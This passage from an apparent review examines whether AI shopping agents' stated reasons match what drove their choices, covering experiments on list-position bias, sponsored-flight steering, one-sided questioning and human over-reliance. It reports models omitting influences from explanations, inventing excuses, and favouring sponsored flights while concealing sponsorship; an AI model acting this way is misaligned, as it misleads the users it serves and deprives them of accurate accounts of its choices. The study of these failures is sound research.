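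The models generally mentioned influential attributes more often. The rank correlation between influence and mentions (1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated) ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. The clearest exception was place in the list, which had 4.1% of the influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons. First place was worth $11.70 a night on average, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash it raised a hotel's chances of being chosen by about 26 percentage points. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which had 9.4% of the influence.

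The models also cited factors that had little influence on average. One model mentioned whether the hotel belonged to a chain in 55% of its reasons, but chain membership accounted for only 2.0% of the influence on choices and, on average, slightly reduced a hotel's chances. The 2.0% is an average over all 12 models, though, and chain membership may have influenced this model more than the others. An average effect near zero can also hide larger effects that helped a hotel in some choices and hurt it in others.

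The failure to mention list position is harder to explain away. But the study compares totals, so it can't show whether any particular reason was faithful. A model could mention price in the right share of its reasons but in the wrong cases.

Baig and colleagues also had the models write the reason before the choice. This changed no attribute's effect by more than 0.8 points, so the order made little difference for reasons this short. It might matter more for longer reasoning.

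Other shopping experiments collected reasons but examined them less closely. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read their shopping agents' thoughts and notes and record whether these mentioned price, ratings, the added sales sentence or something else. The mentions fitted the measured effects on the agents' choices well. However, the agents were told to write down all the product information they might need, so they would have mentioned prices and ratings even if these hadn't affected their choices. The analysis, which the researchers call preliminary, also had no category for viewing order, which strongly affected many agents' choices.

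The agents in ACES had to explain their criteria and compare the products before buying. Allouah and colleagues examined the explanations from cases where an agent failed a test with one right answer. In one test, eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9.3% of the time. In another, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

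In some of the failed explanations, the agent treated all the products as identical. In others, it recognised the better product but chose a different one without saying why. In a third group, it made excuses, for instance that the lower price must be a display error or that the "standard" price was preferable. The researchers give no counts, and they didn't test whether the excuses caused the choices. They also didn't compare the agents' reasons with the measured effects of badges and position in this analysis.

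The price-equivalent audit by Buecheler and colleagues can't show whether an agent's stated reasons match what moved its choice, because its models gave only one-word answers, without reasons.

A model may choose well but still explain its choice badly. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* found that language models' ability to rank products for repurchase and their ability to pick out the relevant evidence did not necessarily improve together.

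### Can a model report its own weights?

A model may leave a factor out of its explanation because it cannot detect that the factor affected its choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can describe the weight they give each attribute when choosing. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each buyer had five randomly drawn weights, for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The training examples did not include these weights.

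The models couldn't infer the weights from what people usually like, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. After training, their choices followed the weights closely. The researchers then asked the models, in fresh sessions where they couldn't see any of their own choices, how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and about zero, respectively, so the trained models' reports were more than informed guesses. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models produced these reports by introspection. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model could learn to predict its own answers better than other models could. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to take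 risks described themselves as risk-seeking.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. Such reports are far too imprecise to explain a close decision such as the one between laptops A and B, which flipped when the weight on price rose from 0.40 to 0.43. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for buyers outside those examples. The training also improved the models' reports of weights they had before the experiment. So providers could train agents to explain themselves better if they measure the real weights and check the reports against them.

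All five attributes were things a buyer might reasonably care about, so the study doesn't show whether a model can report being influenced by a badge or by an option's first place in a list. The models also reported how they weigh attributes in general, without a completed choice to justify, whereas an agent explaining a booking already knows which hotel it has to defend.

### True reasons that the person doesn't share

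An agent can give a reason that describes a product accurately but doesn't fit the person's preferences. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) describes someone who likes warm, funny and comforting films. A recommender suggests an acclaimed prison drama about hope and redemption, which may suit this viewer well enough. But it explains the suggestion by praising the film's realistic portrayal of suffering, which the viewer has always avoided.

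Wang calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation and distinguishes it from a false one ("directed by Spielberg" when Nolan directed it) and a generic one ("it's a popular movie"). An explanation is inconsistent if it recommends the item for some feature *f* that meets both of these conditions:

*f* is not among the features the person has liked before, and *g*(*f*) < *τ*

Here *g*(*f*) is how much the person would like the feature, and *τ* is the lowest value that counts as liking it. The second condition allows for new interests, so an explanation may appeal to something the person hasn't tried. Nobody can observe *g* directly, so Wang estimates it from the person's history. A checker can therefore flag a good reason because the history is short or out of date.

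Checks against product data don't catch this fault, since every statement is true. Wang traces it mainly to generic facts that connect many products and crowd out more personal ones when a system gathers evidence. The proposed remedy, PURE, selects evidence that is correct and close to the person's tastes before a language model writes the explanation. In tests on three datasets, it reduced inconsistent explanations and factual errors.

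For a personal agent, this remedy carries a risk. Suppose an agent misreads its principal and books a hotel for its lively bar, although she wants quiet. An explanation that cites the bar would annoy her, but it would show her the mistake. If the provider's software filters out reasons she won't like, she reads about the short walk to the station instead and doesn't discover the mistake until her stay. Wang treats agreement with the person's preferences as part of faithfulness, but in the causal sense the filtered explanation is less faithful than the one that cites the bar.

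### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

One could argue that the cause of a choice doesn't matter if the choice is good, just as a proof is no worse because its author guessed the theorem first. Hallak and colleagues similarly call advice good if it satisfies the firm requirements, rests on accurate product facts and makes a defensible trade-off. They don't treat the written answer as a record of the model's computation. Some systems separate justification from cause by design. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model writes the explanations after the recommendation, whatever method produced it. Part of each explanation describes how the item meets the user's stated requirements.

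This reply works when the reasons contain everything needed to settle the question. Suppose a man asks for the cheapest direct train to York that arrives before eleven. The agent picks the 8.02 because it is at the top of the list, but explains that it is the cheapest direct train that arrives in time. He can check that against the timetable. If it's true, the agent has booked the right train, and how it chose makes no difference to this journey.

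In most purchases, more than one option fits the stated reasons. If three hotels are under £150, near the station and quiet, those reasons justify shortlisting all three but not choosing one over the others.

An unfaithful reason also leads the principal to correct the wrong thing. Suppose the agent followed the badge but cited the quiet rooms. The principal decides she would rather pay less and put up with some noise, so she tells the agent to give quiet less weight. On the next trip it follows the badge again, and she has weakened a preference that had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

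The reply is even weaker when she can't check the reasons before she pays. She can't hear an Edinburgh street from home, so she depends on the agent having considered what guests wrote about the noise. If it ignored those reviews, its claim that the rooms are quiet could be true only by luck.

A traveller may also pay for something she never asked for. In the hotel experiment, the models choosing for the business traveller treated an eco-certificate as worth $39 a night, although the request mentioned only convenience and reliability. Some business travellers would gladly pay that, but they can't decide whether to if the agent's explanation mentions only the rating and the location. The explanation could also leave out a payment from the hotel to the agent's provider.

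### How well people explain their own choices

People also often fail to notice what influenced their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

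Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a failure they called choice blindness. They asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details that only the face they had rejected had. A language model is in a similar position when it is given the record of a booking and asked to explain the choice.

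A gap between what people say and what they do can also come from how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they wanted in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. The two hardly matched when the researchers measured those qualities by features of the text, but matched somewhat when other participants judged them. The hotel study searched for keywords to find reasons, so it may have missed some that the models worded unusually.

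People also leave influences out of the reasons they give, but that doesn't excuse agents, which can leave out much larger ones. In ABxLab, seeing a product first changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, which could be chance, and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 89. A shopper who doesn't mention the order has usually left out very little. Agents are also easier to test, because a person can see a product for the first time only once, while a tester can rerun an agent on the same saved page hundreds of times and compare the results with the reasons it gives.

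## What happens to the explanation when the provider profits from the choice?

A provider that earns money from its agent's choice has a reason to influence that choice and to leave the influence out of the explanation. Other influences on the agent, such as a badge or a place in a list, may not benefit the provider. In experiments from 2026, a mild instruction to favour sponsors led many models to recommend a much worse deal, and models often did not mention the sponsorship. A provider can also influence the choice before the agent compares options, by deciding what the agent asks.

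### How the money enters

Advertisers pay the provider to show their products to the user, often for each click, whether or not she buys. Sellers pay a commission, which is a share of the price, only if she buys. A provider can also sell its own products and keep the profit. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, point out that the chatbots of travel and shopping companies such as Booking.com and Amazon already have to balance pleasing users with making money.

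Commissions create a conflict even if every seller pays the same rate. Wu and colleagues write the company's gain as:

company's gain from a sale = base profit + commission rate × price

At a 10% commission, a provider earns $60 on a $600 flight and $135 on a $1,350 flight. Even a provider with no favourite airline would earn more if its agent chose the more expensive flight.

What the agent needs to explain depends on whether the provider's financial interest influences its choice. If the provider tells the agent to favour some sellers, an explanation that omits this instruction is incomplete. But if the provider only shows an advert beside the answer without changing it, the agent can explain its choice honestly without mentioning the advertiser.

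### What the main assistants do and disclose

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled adverts may appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. A separate system picks them by relevance and advertisers' bids, and OpenAI says that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the adverts, so a user who wants to ask about one has to share it with the model first. She can also open a menu to learn why she is seeing it. OpenAI has so far offered ChatGPT Wallet to users on the Plus and Pro plans, which carry no adverts.

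A second help page, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, covers the products that ChatGPT itself suggests. It says these are not adverts and no OpenAI partnership influences them. ChatGPT selects them for relevance to the request, using product data, its memory of the user and the model's existing knowledge. It ranks the shops that sell a product by factors such as availability, price and quality.

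The page lists some weaknesses. ChatGPT writes labels such as "Budget-friendly" itself, and that label may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. The first price a user sees usually comes from the first shop listed and may not be the lowest. The page describes how the system works in general but doesn't explain why one particular lamp came first. A user can see whether an advert has a label, but she has to take OpenAI's word that money doesn't affect the rest.

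The company made a similar promise in September 2025, when it launched a "Buy" button for which merchants paid a fee. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) quotes its statement that results were "organic and unsponsored", and reports that the fee did not affect them. OpenAI has since let merchants use their own checkouts instead, according to its *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*. It is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advert can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, which can also give reasons but works for the seller.

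Google puts adverts closer to the answer. In October 2026 it extended adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries, and in the US to follow-up questions. It promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Rijo (2026) found four sponsored placements in a single answer (*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). Google has also tested a product list under the headings "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz (2026), who covers search engines for a living, studied screenshots of the list and still wasn't sure whether sellers had paid for the items under "All products", so an ordinary shopper probably couldn't tell either (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*). Google also plans to bring adverts to its Gemini assistant and to use conversations to spot when someone wants to buy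 (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

Anthropic keeps adverts out of conversations with Claude, as *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reported in February 2026.

### A flight at twice the price

Wu and colleagues tested how models behave when the provider lets money influence their answers. The 23 models, from seven families, included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each acted as the assistant of a flight-booking company that earned a commission from a few airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the model to prioritize those airlines but let the model decide. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

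In the first experiment, a user asked for a recommendation and the model chose between two flights with comparable schedules, one sponsored and the other about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In the second experiment, the user had already decided and asked the model to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers took four measurements:

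- **Surfacing:** the model brings up the sponsored flight although nobody asked about it.
- **Positive framing:** it describes the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user asked for.
- **Price concealment:** it leaves out the price, which hides the unfavourable comparison.
- **Sponsorship concealment:** it doesn't tell the user that the flight is sponsored.

The last three count only replies that brought up the sponsored flight. These are the results for five of the newer models, averaged over types of user and levels of reasoning:

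| Model | Recommended sponsored flight (first experiment) | Surfaced it | Framed it positively | Concealed price | Concealed sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

(The paper's text gives lower surfacing rates for Claude 4.5 Opus than its table does, between 28% and 50%.)

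The sponsoring airline was chosen at random, so an impartial assistant would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always did. Claude 4.5 Opus described the sponsored flight fairly, almost never praising it and always giving its price. But it hardly ever told users about the sponsorship, so they rarely learned why it had mentioned the flight.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, flying times or stops in any reply. Checking those facts would therefore not have exposed the concealment, even though on average 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. The concealment figures come only from the second experiment, so they don't show how often models in the first experiment gave the real reason for recommending the sponsored flight. A reply could also mention the partnership without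 saying that it had affected the advice.

### Wealth, commission rates and instructions

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose jobs and circumstances suggested wealth (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). A user who mentions a well-paid job may therefore get a more expensive recommendation. A list of the flight's merits would not reveal that her job affected the recommendation, nor would a notice that the airline pays commission.

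In a follow-up, the researchers varied both the user's wealth and the commission, from 1% to 20% of the price. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. If other models behave similarly, a small commission does little to protect the user, because the instruction to favour the airline causes the bias whatever the rate.

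A provider's assurance that it tells its agent to put users first also needs testing. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of cases, for reasons the paper doesn't establish.

### What a user can do by asking differently

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Under the same kind of instruction, the open models recommended the sponsored flight between 17% and 81% of the time, and 46.9% on average. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message to see whether it would protect her:

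| What the user adds | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

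The last request, which gives the paper its title, asks for a table and also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule without a table already brought the open models down to 2.4%, so the table may have contributed very little. The best sign that the table helps comes from GPT-4o, which picked the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials under the rule and in none with the table, but those two requests also differ in other ways. Isolating the table's effect would require asking for a table and letting the model choose the criterion.

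The rule works because it replaces the model's judgement with a criterion that the sponsored flight is bound to fail. This suits a traveller who cares mainly about price, but someone who would pay more for a quieter hotel can't use it. Instructing the model to "pick the best one" instead would leave the choice to the model's judgement again.

A table is still useful as an explanation, whether or not it changes the agent's choice. It shows the user the flight the agent passed over and its price, so she can compare the two herself. But it can't show her a flight that the provider kept out of the search. In these experiments, the model was always given the cheaper flight.

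### How far the results depend on the judge

Both teams used another AI model to read the replies and decide, for example, whether they disclosed the sponsorship. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from the open models in each experiment:

| Judged to have happened | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 65% | 71% | 47% |
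| Surfaced it | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Concealed its price | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| Concealed the sponsorship | 5% | 34% | 33% |

These concealment rates appear to cover all replies, including those that never mentioned the sponsored flight. Among replies that did mention it, GPT-4o detected concealment in 72% on average.

The judges largely agreed on whether a reply brought up the sponsored flight, but not on whether it disclosed the sponsorship. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. On sponsorship concealment, kappa was 0.14 between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini objected to nearly the same number of replies, but their kappa was only 0.56, so they often objected to different ones.

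Such a measurement can easily go wrong. At first, the judge also saw the models' written reasoning, which a user might never read. The reasoning named the sponsors and repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the company's instructions. The judge counted this as disclosure, so the measured concealment rate was 3%. The rate rose sharply once the researchers showed the judge only what the user would see.

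Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, and their concealment rates could be quite different with another judge. The effect of the user's added requests depends much less on the judge. With the table request, the rate of sponsored picks was between 1.0% and 1.9% under all three judges.

Another reason for caution is that the first study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and providers have since released newer ones. The replication added some from 2026, such as Qwen 3.6, which recommended the sponsored flight 73% of the time, so the problem had not disappeared by that spring. Neither study tested a live booking service. The results show what models tend to do when a provider asks them to favour sponsors, but not how many providers make that request.

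### The question the agent doesn't ask

A provider can also profit without changing how the agent compares the options. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, studies an assistant that asks the user what she wants before recommending anything. If it asks only about attributes on which the sponsored product excels, she can answer honestly and still get the wrong product.

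One of Li's examples has two pairs of headphones, A and B, each scored from 0 to 10 on three attributes. Suppose the provider profits from B, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

| | Attribute the question omits | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| First buyer's weights | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | |
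| Second buyer's weights | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | |

Both buyers answer "comfort", which is true for each of them. The recommender therefore picks B for both. To measure how well this serves them, Li uses a weighted sum with a small deduction for price:

value to the buyer = sum of weight × score ÷ 10 − (price − lowest price) ÷ 400

For the second buyer, B is worth 0.801 and A 0.530, so the recommendation is right. It is wrong for the first buyer, who cares most about the attribute the assistant never mentioned and for whom B is worth 0.525 and A 0.760.

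She could get this explanation: "You said comfort matters more to you than battery life, and B is the more comfortable pair." It is true, reflects what she said, and gives the recommender's reason for choosing B. It is faithful by the standards of the previous section, but the choice is poor. The recommender has no information about who the sponsor is, so removing the sponsorship and rerunning only the final comparison would change nothing, and a tester would have to go back and change the question.

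Li tested this with 40 cases covering chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. In each case, GPT-6 Sol wrote one question, a simulated buyer answered it honestly from hidden weights, and a recommender that had no information about the sponsorship chose a product. GPT-6 Sol worked under one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The soft instruction mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but was still to be helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

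The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after either neutral or soft questions, and in 70% after targeted ones. Compared with neutral questions, targeted ones made the outcome worse for the buyer in 12 cases and better in none. They worsened a simple statistical recommender's choices about as much as the language model's, so the problem was the questions rather than how a language model reasons.

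Checking the explanation alone would have missed the problem with the targeted questions. An AI judge read 20 of the recommendations that followed these questions and found all 20 consistent with the visible evidence, including five that were clearly poor for the buyer. When Li had the judge assess separately whether each question covered the main trade-off, it found that none did. An auditor who has the whole conversation and the product data can therefore spot the problem without knowing what the buyer really wants.

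The soft instruction had no effect, and the questions asked under it covered both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases. The harm came only from an explicit order to leave something out, and the experiment doesn't show that any company gives such an order. Because the buyers were simulated and every product category used the same simple pattern of strengths, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on people.

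### When the platforms write the reasons

An agent may also get its reasons from companies that profit from the sale. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a user's agent sends her request to six shopping platforms. Each platform returns one product and an explanation of up to three sentences, written for that request. The agent ranks the best three products and gives her a reason for each, and she buys one or none. The platforms' explanations can address exactly what she asked for, unlike the sales phrases in a listing.

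Six platforms followed three policies, with two platforms for each policy. Strict platforms stuck to the evidence and pointed out limitations. Balanced ones gave the main benefit and any important drawback. Exaggerating ones wrote confidently and played down drawbacks. No platform was allowed to invent facts about a product. The requests were based on real Amazon purchase histories for musical instruments, video games and sports equipment.

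The exaggerating platforms made up a third of the market, but the agent put their products first 73% to 78% of the time. Their advantage was greatest when every platform stocked the same goods. When platforms with different policies offered the same top-ranked product, the agent preferred the exaggerated description in 97.5% of cases, a preference that only the wording could explain.

The agent might explain such a choice by repeating the platform's claim that the product is an ideal fit. If that wording persuaded the agent, the explanation may even be faithful to how it chose, but the user would still be reading a sales pitch from the agent that is supposed to represent her.

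Hong and colleagues also tested a remedy. After each purchase, the agent compared the platform's claims with the buyer's review and recorded whether they were accurate. It judged the claims, not the product. In one case, a platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was really a bass speaker and might sound different. The buyer disliked the sound and returned it, but the platform kept a high reliability rating because it had warned her.

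With these records, the exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell to between 36% and 41%. Purchases of the product that the real Amazon customer had liked rose by about 5.8 percentage points. The effect on purchases was smaller because buyers could already choose a product lower on the list.

AI models played the platforms, the agent and the buyers, and also wrote the reviews, so real shoppers might give less consistent feedback. The size of the problem also depends on the agent's model. For sports equipment, exaggeration won 78% of first places with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 46% with GLM-5.2. The remedy also needs repeated purchases, so it suits groceries better than something bought once a decade, such as a sofa.

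### What disclosure would expose

Disclosure works best when an advert appears beside an answer that the advert didn't influence. The user then needs only a label she can understand, though Google's "All products" test shows that even labelling can go wrong.

A commission on the chosen option is also easy to disclose, but "we earn money from this airline" doesn't tell the user whether the agent would have chosen the same flight anyway. The provider could find out by rerunning the request with and without its instruction to favour the airline, just as a tester would with a badge. It could then tell her that, without that instruction, the agent usually picks the $600 flight. That would be far more useful to her than the commission rate, which made little difference in the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

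Telling the agent about a sponsorship isn't enough to protect the person it represents. In *Advertising to Agents*, four of the five models still chose a heavily promoted software tool more than half the time when it was labeled "Sponsored". Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it less often than chance, which could make a user miss a good option.

A notice about the chosen product doesn't show which sellers the provider left out because they pay no commission. To show that, the agent would have to list where it searched and say whether payment decides which sellers it can see. An ordinary notice also doesn't reveal whether the agent's questions were one-sided. The buyer of the headphones might learn that the provider profits from B and still not realise that the agent never asked about the attribute she cares about most. An explanation could make this clear by listing every important difference between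 the finalists and marking those the agent never asked about. If a platform supplied any of the reasons, the agent would have to say who wrote them and whether the platform's earlier claims proved true. Proposals to give agents a legal duty of loyalty would go further and restrict some of these conflicts rather than just disclose them.

A conflict of interest would be most deeply hidden if the provider trained it into the model. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions, but they note that a provider could also train a model to favour sponsors. The provider would then have no instruction to disclose or remove, and the model might be unable to report the preference. An outsider could still look for it by swapping the airlines' names, as in the earlier tests with shops and news outlets.

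## What do people understand from these explanations, and what do they do with them?

People usually like getting reasons, and in many experiments reasons make them more willing to accept an AI system's answer, even when the answer is wrong. Explanations help people avoid bad choices mainly when the explanation makes a mistake quick to spot. Much of the evidence comes from quiz questions and mazes, which researchers can score against a right answer. Few experiments have involved people buying things through an agent.

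### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and decision quality

Studies of explanations often mix four outcomes. For the woman booking a hotel in Edinburgh, they would look like this:

| Outcome | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | She likes the explanation | Ask her to rate it |
| Trust | She believes that the agent chooses well | Ask her, or see whether she lets it book |
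| Understanding | She can predict the agent's choices or correct them | Change the guesthouse's price and ask what the agent will pick |
| Decision quality | She accepts hotels that suit her and rejects those that don't | Show her good and bad choices and count her mistakes |

Over-reliance is part of decision quality, and researchers measure it as a rate:

over-reliance rate = bad recommendations accepted ÷ all bad recommendations

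The over-reliance rate, the share of bad recommendations a person accepts, can rise while decisions improve on average. Suppose an agent recommends 100 hotels, of which 80 suit the traveller. Without reasons, she accepts 60 of the 80 good ones and 10 of the 20 bad ones, so she makes 70 right decisions. With persuasive reasons, she accepts 76 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones. She now makes 80 right decisions (76 acceptances and 4 rejections), but her over-reliance rate rises from 50% to 80%. She would also have made 80 right decisions by accepting every recommendation without reading it. If the agent were right only 57% of the time, as in Visa's shopping test, the same acceptance rates would give her 63 right decisions with reasons and 64 without.

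*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) points out that in a group of earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI systems were much better at the task than the people. People would therefore also have done better by trusting the AI blindly.

It is harder to judge whether someone should have accepted an AI's suggestion when shopping than in a quiz. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of taste. If an agent suggests a hotel that is quiet but a long walk from the station, only the traveller can judge whether accepting it was a mistake.

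### Explanations that reassure without informing

People can prefer an invented explanation to a true one. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), a language model explained film recommendations. In one version, the model received the actual link that the recommender had followed, for example from a drama the viewer had watched to another drama. In another, it received neither this link nor the viewer's history, so it made up tastes for the viewer. The 216 participants rated explanations from five versions, including these two, on six qualities. The invented explanations scored highest, averaging 3.63 out of 5, and the ones based on the real link scored lowest, averaging 3.12.

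Length may account for much of the difference. The explanations based on the real link averaged about 28 words, and people gave higher ratings to longer texts and to texts that were harder to read. The participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else. A viewer would probably notice if an explanation cited a film she had never seen, but would find it harder to spot a false account of how the recommender works.

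Participants in Wardatzky and colleagues' study gave their highest ratings, 3.78 on average, to the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. The researchers didn't test whether it would. All six of their measures, including "perceived understanding", record what people think of an explanation.

A neutral tone can also reassure people. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that gives product advice. One called its answers "transparent and fair", and another liked that it didn't praise their choice. Two of the seven worried that a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive products. They wouldn't be able to tell from its tone whether it did. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight or disclosed the sponsorship.

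Even an empty explanation may increase trust. For example, "I chose this hotel because it best matches your needs" is empty because the agent could write it about any hotel. Fok cites studies in which people trusted an AI system more simply because it gave an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. But in Winikoff's survey, explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with no explanation.

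### Accepting wrong answers

In an early experiment on shopping with a language model, people liked the tool but missed its mistakes. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the tool finished faster, enjoyed the task more and chose about as accurately when the tool was right.

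The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to report its cargo space with the seats up instead of down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. Many people relied on the wrong figure. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the figures that were more likely to be wrong, and people spotted substantially more errors. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but newer models can still mix up two versions of a product.

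Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model, and varied whether each answer was right, had an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones.

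The explanations in this experiment supported the answer but didn't describe how the model had reached it. Most agents' after-the-fact explanations do the same, so a similar effect is likely when an agent defends its choice of hotel.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This result rests on few examples, since only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Still, it suggests that if a provider's software removes contradictions from an agent's reasons without fixing the choice, the principal loses a useful warning.

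Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. So a principal who gets a fluent paragraph about the hotel may never ask about the guesthouse.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

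The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way alone was hard, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written route ("left, up, right…") contained the same information but did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it step by step. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

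A simplified version of the argument says that checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the choice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss from a wrong choice > cost of checking

Suppose one recommended hotel in five is unsuitable, a check catches half of those, and staying in an unsuitable hotel is as bad for the traveller as losing £100. Checking each recommendation is then worth up to £10 of her time. An explanation helps if it makes checking quicker or more likely to reveal a mistake. If checking takes as long as comparing the hotels herself, she may as well compare them, though she is more likely to trust the agent.

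Fok reaches a similar conclusion from a list of 29 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Fok decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the pattern may be less consistent than it looks.

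Fok also argues that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. A highlighted route proves the exit is right, however the AI found it. But no short proof shows that a hotel is the best of thirty. The traveller can check in a minute that it meets her request, while checking that nothing else suits her better takes nearly as long as doing the search. An explanation can shorten the second check by naming the closest rejected option and the reason for rejecting it.

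### Limits on the reader's side

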